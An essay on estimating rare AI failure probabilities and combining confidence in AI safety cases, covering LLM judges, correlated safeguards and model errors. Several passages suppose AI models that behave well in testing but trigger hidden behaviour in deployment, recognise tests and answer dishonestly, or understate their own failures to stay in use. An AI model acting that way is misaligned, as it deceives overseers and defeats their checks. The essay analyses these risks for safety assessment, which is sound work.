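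The same researchers used 30% of the rephrased queries to accurately forecast the highest probability among the other 70%. But the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and came from the same source. Jones and colleagues also drew their test and deployment queries from the same source, so neither study covered attackers who adapt to the model or users who find new uses for it. A developer can reduce this problem by sampling prompts from a trial release, but the sample won't include attacks that nobody has invented yet.

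### Errors of AI judges

Someone also has to decide which outputs are failures. With thousands or millions of outputs, researchers usually give that job to another language model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the basic formula. If the true failure rate is θ, the judge catches a share s of the failures, and it wrongly flags a share f of the harmless outputs, then

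flagged rate = θ × s + (1 − θ) × f

Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1 harmless output in 1,000. The judge then flags about 1 output in 1,000, roughly 100 times the true failure rate. Nearly all the flags are false, like the monitor's alarms in the earlier base-rate example.

Solving the formula for θ removes the bias if s and f are known exactly:

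θ = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating s and f from outputs that people have labelled. For rare failures, this takes an enormous number of labels. In the example, a relative error of 1% in f roughly doubles the corrected failure rate or reduces it to almost zero. Estimating f to within 1% requires about 10,000 false alarms, and so about 10 million labelled harmless outputs. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the safety threshold instead of the estimate, but has the same difficulty. To show that the true failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, the developer would have to show that fewer than 0.1009% of outputs are flagged, when false alarms alone account for 0.1% of outputs.

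Human labels contain errors too, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that these errors carry through to the corrected estimate. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, uses a judge that over-reports violations. It therefore uses the corrected rate only as a sensitivity check and reports as a lower bound the violations that software could verify.

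Developers can easily deal with false alarms by having people review every flagged output. In a million outputs, the judge in the example would flag about 1,009, of which 9 are real failures, and a small team could read them all. Missed failures are harder to deal with because nobody reads the outputs that the judge passes. Developers can measure the share of failures the judge catches only for kinds of failure they already have examples of. A capable model could also cause harm that the judge does not recognise.

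False alarms distort estimates even more in importance sampling. In the earlier example, half of the balanced copy's outputs were harmless, each with a weight of about 2, compared with 0.0002 for a real failure. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless output in a sample of 100, the estimate would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50. This is a good reason to identify failures with exact rules instead of a judge. Yang and colleagues could check for a token by matching text, and a program identified the failures in the secret-code example.

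### Behaviour that appears only in deployment

Hilton gives an example of a failure that sampling could not detect. Suppose a model normally behaves well, but checks with every input whether the year is 2032 and does something completely different if it is. Testers could change the dates in the news articles they show it, but a capable model might notice other inconsistencies and conclude that it is being tested. The samples would then contain no failures from which to extrapolate. Reversing a fine-tune would not help either if the fine-tuning was unrelated to the behaviour.

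The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a rare failure from the model's internals, without finding an input that causes it. Cryptography shows that this is possible in principle. A good hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that no computer could find an input whose output begins with 100 zero bits. But we can still estimate the chance that a random input produces such an output, which is about 1 in 10^30.

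The method treats the model and a catastrophe detector as one large network. The analyst describes the inputs by a probability distribution, then calculates how each layer transforms it. The distribution at the last layer gives the probability that the detector goes off. In the simplest version, the analyst approximates the activations at every layer with a multivariate normal distribution that has the right averages and correlations.

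Suppose the detector goes off only when 20 internal features are all active, and each is active in 1 case in 100. If the features are independent, the detector goes off in 1 case in 10^40, which is too rare to measure by sampling. But if a single cause activates all of them, it goes off in 1 case in 100. The estimate depends almost entirely on how the features are related, just as the reactor calculation depended on whether one flood could disable both pumps.

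The Alignment Research Center argues that rough estimates could still be useful. A well-behaved model would almost never take a complicated catastrophic action by accident, while a model that only pretended to behave well would sometimes take one deliberately. An estimator would only have to detect that large difference. Hilton adds that analysts could randomise the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name, and look for internal features that would together trigger the behaviour, without having to construct a convincing document from 2032.

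Members of Hilton's audience were sceptical. One asked how anyone could find a distribution that includes the trigger without knowing what the trigger is. Another asked why the failure rate on ordinary inputs should help predict the rate on inputs chosen by an attacker. Hilton replied that adversarial training, in which developers search for bad inputs and train the model on them, has the same problem. That is true, but the estimate still depends on somebody's guess about the inputs.

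The Alignment Research Center concedes that nobody knows how to build a detector with the required properties, and that its methods had not beaten importance sampling in experiments. Hilton reports that in the small transformers, normal distributions described typical values well but not the tails, which are what matter for rare failures.

The centre's researchers conjecture that for anything random sampling can estimate, a method that uses the network's structure can do at least as well. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) supports this for one simple kind of network. Its method estimated average outputs substantially more efficiently than sampling, without running any samples, and Parulekar and Liu note that it could also beat sampling on some low-probability events. Those networks were untrained and had random weights. A trained language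 model could contain a hidden rule like the one about 2032, and nobody has yet shown that the method can find such a rule.

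## From single estimates to the conclusion of a safety case

A safety case combines many estimates, and its top claim can be far less certain than any one of them. The difference depends on how the estimates relate to one another and on whether the argument connecting them is sound, so an analyst can start with accurate numbers and still reach a badly wrong conclusion.

### Combining confidence in the parts

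Assurance 2.0 is Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases. An assessor first checks the logic and deals with the defeaters, and only then puts numbers on the confidence that remains. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gives two rules for calculating confidence in a claim from confidence in its subclaims. The product rule multiplies the confidences:

confidence in the claim = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

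The sum-of-doubts rule works with doubt, which is 1 minus confidence:

doubt about the claim ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both rules, but only the product rule needs it. The chance that at least one of several subclaims is false never exceeds the sum of their individual chances of being false, even if the subclaims are dependent.

They applied the rules to one small part of their cyber example, the claim that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. Three subclaims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within the next five days, and the system goes offline within one more day. Each subclaim also needs trustworthy evidence, and the three together must be enough to establish the claim, which makes seven components. With illustrative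 confidences mostly between 60% and 90%, the product rule gave 20% confidence in the claim. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the other rule could not guarantee any minimum confidence.

Barrett and colleagues then calculated how much confidence each component needs for the claim to reach 95% confidence. Under the sum-of-doubts rule, the seven components can share a total doubt of 5%, or 0.71% each. Under the product rule, each needs a confidence of 0.95^(1/7). Both rules therefore require about 99.3% confidence in every component.

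No simulated panel has shown that it can supply such figures. Repeated runs of Barrett and colleagues' panel typically varied by 4 to 7 percentage points, several times the permitted doubt. A reviewer would need about 420 similar claims, all true, to check that claims rated 99.3% are true that often.

Real safety cases are also much larger. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, counted the parts of six published cases and found an average of 370 per case, including 144 claims and 110 pieces of evidence. If 95% confidence in the top claim depended equally on 110 pieces of evidence, the sum-of-doubts rule would allow each a doubt of about 1 in 2,200. Diemert and Weber estimate that rating a case of this size takes 13 to 26 hours, assuming five minutes for each judgement about evidence. A language model could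 do the work in minutes, but that would not make a doubt of 1 in 2,200 easier to justify.

Also, under both rules, every extra claim with any doubt lowers the result, so a developer who writes down more of the conditions for safety gets a lower confidence figure than one who leaves them out. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the result by hand to compensate, but Barrett and colleagues object that such adjustments are subjective and hard to reproduce.

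### How the subclaims relate

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either rule for general use, because the results are very low and hardly reflect the structure of the argument. Instead, they choose the calculation according to how the subclaims support the claim. The table shows their options applied to three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

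| How the subclaims support the claim | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, and nothing is known about their dependence | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Product | 61% |
| All must be true, and each is more likely once the earlier ones hold | 90% × 89% × 95% | 76% |
| Each covers a separate and equally important share of the risk | Average | 85% |
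| One subclaim covers everything that the others cover | Highest | 90% |
| Each addresses the whole risk in an independent way | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The remaining doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150, although the three confidences are the same in nearly every row. An assessor's view of the argument's structure can therefore matter more than the accuracy of the estimates. For the seven-day claim, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the product rule was correct, because each subclaim is already conditional on the previous step succeeding.

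The last row is the most attractive to a developer. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no dangerous leftover code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If their errors are independent, the doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. But someone must judge whether the two methods are independent, and Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by the confidence in that judgement. If that confidence is 90%, the result falls from 99.5% to 89.5%. This is too low, since testing alone would still give 95% if the two methods turned out to overlap. Still, the example shows that most of the remaining doubt can come from the assumption of independence.

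Averaging has the opposite weakness. Graydon and Holloway, who criticize such methods, average one subclaim at 95% with another at 50% and get 72.5%. Splitting the stronger subclaim into ten, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that each smaller piece would deserve less confidence, and that a subclaim at 50% would already have failed the check of the logic. Their reply works when somebody has noticed the weakness, but a subclaim that a language model has wrongly rated at 99% would pass that check.

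### Safeguards that fail together

The same problem arises when an analyst combines failure probabilities instead of confidences. Suppose an agent's harmful action has to get past four safeguards: the agent's training to refuse, a monitoring model, a limit on permissions and a human reviewer. Each fails once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, all four fail together once in 100 million attempts.

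Now suppose that one event in 1,000 disables all four at once. It might be an attacker who has stolen an administrator's account, or a request so well disguised that the agent, the monitor and the reviewer all take it for routine maintenance and the permission system has been told to allow maintenance. If c is the probability of this common cause, and q is the chance that each safeguard fails for reasons of its own, then

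P(all four fail) = c + (1 − c) × q⁴

Each safeguard still fails 1 in 100 times overall, so q is about 0.9%. The second term is less than 1 in 100 million, so the total is almost exactly 1 in 1,000, which is 100,000 times the probability if the failures were independent.

Suppose that 100 of the agent's million tasks a year include a harmful action, and that any one of these actions would be a catastrophe if it got through. With independent safeguards, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is about 1 in a million, well below the target of 1 in 10,000. With the common cause, it is about 1 in 10. If the common cause is instead a permanent defect that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, the yearly chance is about 1 in 1,000, but all 100 harmful actions get through if the defect is present.

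An estimator could correctly rate each of the four safeguards as 1% likely to fail and still be wrong about the chance that all four fail, if it multiplied those answers. The correct method is to ask how likely each safeguard is to fail once the previous ones have failed. In this example, the answers are 1% for the first, 11% for the second, 93% for the third and 99.9% for the fourth. Few people would guess a rise from 1% to 93% without having the common cause in mind.

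Adding safeguards helps only if they keep working when the common cause occurs. The joint failure rate stays at 1 in 1,000 if a developer adds a fifth safeguard that fails with the others, or makes every safeguard ten times more reliable against its own faults. Testing each safeguard separately cannot reveal that they fail together. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 3,000 trials that challenge all four together, without a joint failure, to show that the joint rate is below 1 in 1,000. If nothing is known about dependence, the only safe upper limit on the joint rate is the failure rate of the best single safeguard, which here is 1 in 100.

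Common causes also weaken evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby describe software built from a specification that testers also use to decide which results are correct. A mistake in the specification can therefore produce both a faulty program and a test that passes it. In their example, faulty software passes 33% of the time and correct software 98.5% of the time, so a pass only about triples the odds that the software is correct. It raises confidence that the software is correct from 98.5% to 99.5%. Checking first that the specification is clear enough to test cuts the pass rate of faulty software to 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby say they invented these figures to show the method, so only the pattern is informative.

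Organisations also create dependence. Barrett and colleagues note that monitoring for attacks, updating the safety case and shutting the system down may all rely on the same budget and the same team. A budget cut could weaken all three, and testing the software would not reveal this.

### Estimates that are wrong together

If one model supplies all the estimates, its errors can also share a cause. A model that misses the stolen account will leave it out of the estimate for every safeguard. It will probably give 1% for the fourth safeguard even when the prompt specifies that the first three have failed.

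Shared errors grow quickly when an analyst multiplies estimates together. Suppose a risk is calculated as the product of ten estimates, each wrong by a factor of two. If the errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about nine. But if every estimate is too low, the product is too low by a factor of 1,024.

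Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not remove errors that its runs share, and much of its error may be shared. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), models estimated unfamiliar quantities, and the errors of different runs correlated at 0.70 to 0.95. At those values, even an unlimited number of runs is equivalent to only 1.05 to 1.4 independent estimates. Giving the runs one another's answers and a chance to revise changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

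Combining estimates from different companies' models may add little, because the models tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas earlier research cited by Spiro found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. With a correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. All three models also overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

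That contrast probably overstates the problem. Spiro measured each error as the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so two forecasters who both give a coin toss 50% make identical errors whichever side lands up. Some of the correlation therefore comes from questions nobody could have answered. All three models are also now old, and they may have seen some of the answers in training, although leaving out the most suspicious 27% of questions only changed the correlation to 0.78.

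Questions with known answers avoid the coin-toss problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions.

Given the last figure, asking several models for possible causes of failure may be better than averaging their estimates. An analyst could ask each model to list events that would disable all four safeguards, then have engineers check every suggestion against the actual system. A cause that only one model lists would have almost no effect on an average, but it could be the most useful item on the list. This method would not catch a cause that no model lists.

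### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculation can also fail as a whole. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord and colleagues point out that a report which puts a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives its probability on the condition that the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

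Suppose a safety case reports that a catastrophe has a probability of 1 in a billion, assuming its argument holds. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 100 if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 100, so the total is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the reported figure. Ord and colleagues give an example that uses 1 in 1,000 for both the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw, for a total of just over one in a million.

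Almost none of the total comes from the original calculation, so lowering its result from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion would leave the answer at 1 in 100,000. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 1 in 10^40 that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. Given any realistic chance of a mistake, a figure that small means the same in practice as 1 in a billion. The correction matters only when the reported probability is tiny. If a report gives 10%, correcting for the same doubts changes it to 9.99%.

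An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program produced data in imperial units and another processed the data as metric. An AI developer could make either kind of mistake, for example by treating dependent safeguards as independent, or by using a probability per task as if it were a probability per year.

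Longer arguments have more places for errors. One safety analysis for an American collider used about 30 steps to put the risk of a disaster from exotic matter below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. The argument did have a gap, because it relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural bombardment by particles, and nobody could have observed a world in which the Earth had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom repaired the argument after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was below 1 in a trillion, so a flawed argument does not imply that the danger is large.

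### How likely a flaw is

The formula needs two further probabilities, and both are hard to estimate. For the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues start with the rate at which journals retract scientific papers. The raw rate in medicine is about 6 in 100,000, but one statistical analysis suggests that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so even this range is more likely too low than too high. Studies of hospitals imply that 1% to 2% of drug doses involve an error, even though the staff know that lives are at stake.

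Medical papers and drug doses are not safety cases, so anyone who uses these rates is again choosing a reference class. A developer could collect more relevant evidence by recording how often later reviews find serious mistakes in its own safety cases. It could also deliberately insert errors and see whether reviewers find them. In a small test of this kind by SaferAI, the reviewer caught all three falsified numbers, but a reviewer who misses 63% of errors would still catch all three 5% of the time.

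The probability of a catastrophe if the argument is wrong is even harder to estimate. Barrett and colleagues ran into this problem with their claim about detecting attacks. Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment for any remaining doubt, but this doubt concerned kinds of attack that nobody had yet seen, so there was nothing definite to assess.

A developer can partly avoid this difficulty by working backwards from an acceptable risk. Suppose reviewers have 95% confidence in the argument that the agent's yearly chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. If the remaining 5% is to add no more than another 1 in 10,000, the yearly chance must be at most 1 in 500 even if the argument is wrong. This target is much easier to meet, but the evidence for it must not depend on the argument. An operating record without a catastrophe would have to cover about 1,500 years of the agent's work. A hard limit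 on what the agent can spend or delete might be enough, if it works regardless of why the agent misbehaves.

Ord and colleagues argue that a possible flaw in the reasoning is a reason to raise an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any alternative is higher. They accept that it is no reason to raise a moderate estimate, since the true probability could be either higher or lower. A stronger objection is that some doubt always remains, because no argument is certain. They answer that a second, independent argument can reduce that doubt. A later analysis of the Large Hadron Collider made three arguments: black holes should evaporate, any that did not should still be unable to do harm without being noticed elsewhere in nature, and dense stars that have survived for billions of years limit how fast such objects could grow. An error in one argument does not undermine the others unless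 they share it.

Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. The risks don't cancel in this way for an AI agent with access to payments or laboratory equipment, because it is easy to describe how the agent could cause harm. Finally, they apply the argument to their own method. If the method would raise a reported risk from one in a billion to one in a million, the estimate should still rise to about one in 10 million even when there is a 90% chance that the method is mistaken.

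Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the same formula as a supplement to their method. It can stop a reader from accepting 1 in a billion at face value and show where more work would reduce the risk, although its result is imprecise because its inputs are rough judgements. In the example above, that work would be finding flaws in the argument or limiting the damage if it fails, rather than refining the calculation.

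### Models that assess themselves or their relatives

An AI developer will often find it convenient to use its own models throughout, with one running the agent, a smaller related model monitoring it, and a third estimating how often the monitor fails. The same false assumption could then affect all three. Suppose the agent makes a harmful mistake once in 10,000 tasks and the monitor misses 1% of harmful actions in general tests. If these failures are independent, a harmful mistake gets past the monitor once in a million tasks. But if half of the agent's mistakes come from a false assumption that the monitor shares, the monitor will miss those mistakes, and the rate is about 1 in 20,000. An estimator that shares the assumption would not detect that the one-in-a-million figure is too low.

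*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives evidence that models share blind spots. Two related Llama models, one of which also handles images, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of such questions, although neither company had disclosed a connection. A developer therefore cannot always tell from public information which models are related. Across all the models, the more accurate ones tended to agree more when they were wrong, so the best available model may be a less independent checker than expected.

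These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not give the number a safety case needs, which is the chance that a monitor fails when the agent does. A developer can measure this chance directly by collecting the agent's known mistakes and counting how many the monitor misses. The count will not include mistakes that neither the monitor nor the staff have recognised.

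A model might also be biased in its own favour. It could have learned from its developer's descriptions to rate itself as safe, or it could find its own style of reasoning unusually convincing. A model that wanted to stay in use would have a reason to understate its failures deliberately. Training could also make a model rate itself as less safe than it is. Shared mistakes on exam questions are not evidence for any of these biases, because the models in those comparisons were not judging themselves.

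A developer can test for this bias where failures are common enough to count. It could give the estimator identical incident records and change only the name of the system that produced them. If the estimated failure rate falls when the records carry the estimator's own name, the name is affecting the answer. The developer could also compare the estimates with failure rates it has measured for the model and its competitors. Good results would justify some trust in the model's estimates of failures that common, but a model that recognised the test could answer honestly about those failures and dishonestly about a catastrophe. This is one reason to get the estimate from unrelated models and people as well.

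### The dispute over numbers

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI argue that AI risk assessments should contain probabilities, though some specialists doubt this because the estimates can go wrong in so many ways. They say that most current practice consists of if-then rules, under which a certain test result triggers certain precautions. These rules don't measure the risk, so nobody can say how much the precautions reduce it or whether they are sufficient. Explicit numbers also let experts find the exact step on which they disagree.

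SaferAI cites the 1975 reactor study as a precedent. The study underestimated the risk of a core melt but made its assumptions public, so others could correct them. SaferAI's researchers also credit it with drawing attention to accidents that begin with minor faults, as the one at Three Mile Island did four years later. But they advise against using the exact figures from their own cyber models for decisions. Those figures include estimates from language models, which were lower and less uncertain than the human experts', most of all for highly capable AI. Errors in this direction are especially dangerous in a safety case because they make the risk look both smaller and better understood than it is.

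The online critic who preferred to ask experts directly for the total yearly damage argued that SaferAI's models leave out the most important considerations. If AI makes an attack very profitable, many more criminals will try it. Defenders who lose enough money will improve their defences, the easiest targets will run out, and governments may step in. SaferAI's models hold defences constant and treat the number of attacks, their success and the damage as independent. The critic expected that experts would take these reactions into account if asked for a total.

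SaferAI's researchers agreed that the static models are a serious limitation. They could add links between the factors, but someone would have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might cancel the benefit. They also feared that experts asked for a single total would each imagine a different scenario. Estimating the factors separately also shows where a precaution would help most.

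The critic also objected to treating agreement on narrow questions as a good sign. If experts agree on every factor but would disagree about the total, they must disagree with the model that combines the factors, and the published result doesn't show this. The researchers answered that some disagreement about totals comes from different readings of the question. Both can be true, and asking the same experts for the factors and the total would test this. SaferAI hopes to do this but has lacked the time and money. It has also not yet compared its models with records of real attacks.

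The critic has the better case on the total risk, because factors missing from a model have caused large errors before, including in the reactor study. But SaferAI is more convincing on comparisons, since a model with the wrong total can still help an analyst judge whether a precaution halves the risk, as long as the missing factors affect the risk with and without the precaution about equally.

The 2026 workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe did not settle the matter. They support quantitative models but warn that the methods of nuclear and aerospace engineering depend on analysts being able to list the ways a system can fail. Analysts cannot do this for a general-purpose AI system in an open environment. One alternative they describe replaces precise probabilities with broad bands of risk and requires analysts to record every assumption. A band such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1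 in 100" would show the uncertainty, though it could still miss the true value if the analysts left out an important cause. They also want the models to be evaluated by outsiders and kept up to date by institutions.

Using words instead of numbers does not avoid the problem, as the "fair chance" given to the Bay of Pigs invasion showed. Bloomfield and Rushby accept numbers for limited purposes, mainly to compare options and find weak points.

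### What regulators and companies ask for

Regulators have asked for risk assessment without taking a side in this dispute. According to Jackson and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice tells developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to estimate systemic risk (the law's term for large-scale harm from such models) and to model how it could arise. The code does not define the methods developers should use, so they have little official guidance on whether a simulated panel is acceptable, how to treat common causes, or how much confidence a top claim needs.

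Company frameworks rely mainly on the if-then rules that SaferAI criticises. A company can follow such a rule without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, which avoids the errors described above but leaves it unclear how much risk remains. The safety cases in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks could help assess that risk. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case only confirms a decision the company has already made. A precise probability from a language model could make such a safety case look more rigorous than it is.

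The few detailed reviews suggest that AI safety cases are not yet ready for a single overall number. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model is incapable of scheming, or secretly working against its developers. The company had itself identified important defeaters but still expected the case to hold in the near future. It had neither quantified the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. The reviewers did not calculate their own confidence in the case, because the defeaters were still unresolved.

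*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a worked example called RobotCorp, which includes Google DeepMind's argument as one of its parts. The example was too immature for the confidence figures that Assurance 2.0 calls for, and nobody had yet gathered the evidence for its newest branches. In the borrowed part, test results only weakly supported the stronger claims, such as that the model lacks the stealth of the best human experts.

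The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case recommend that developers who cannot assess their overall confidence at least say which parts of their safety case they consider weakest. This is a more modest request than a probability for the top claim. Reviewers should ideally make their own list before they see the developer's, so that it does not influence them.
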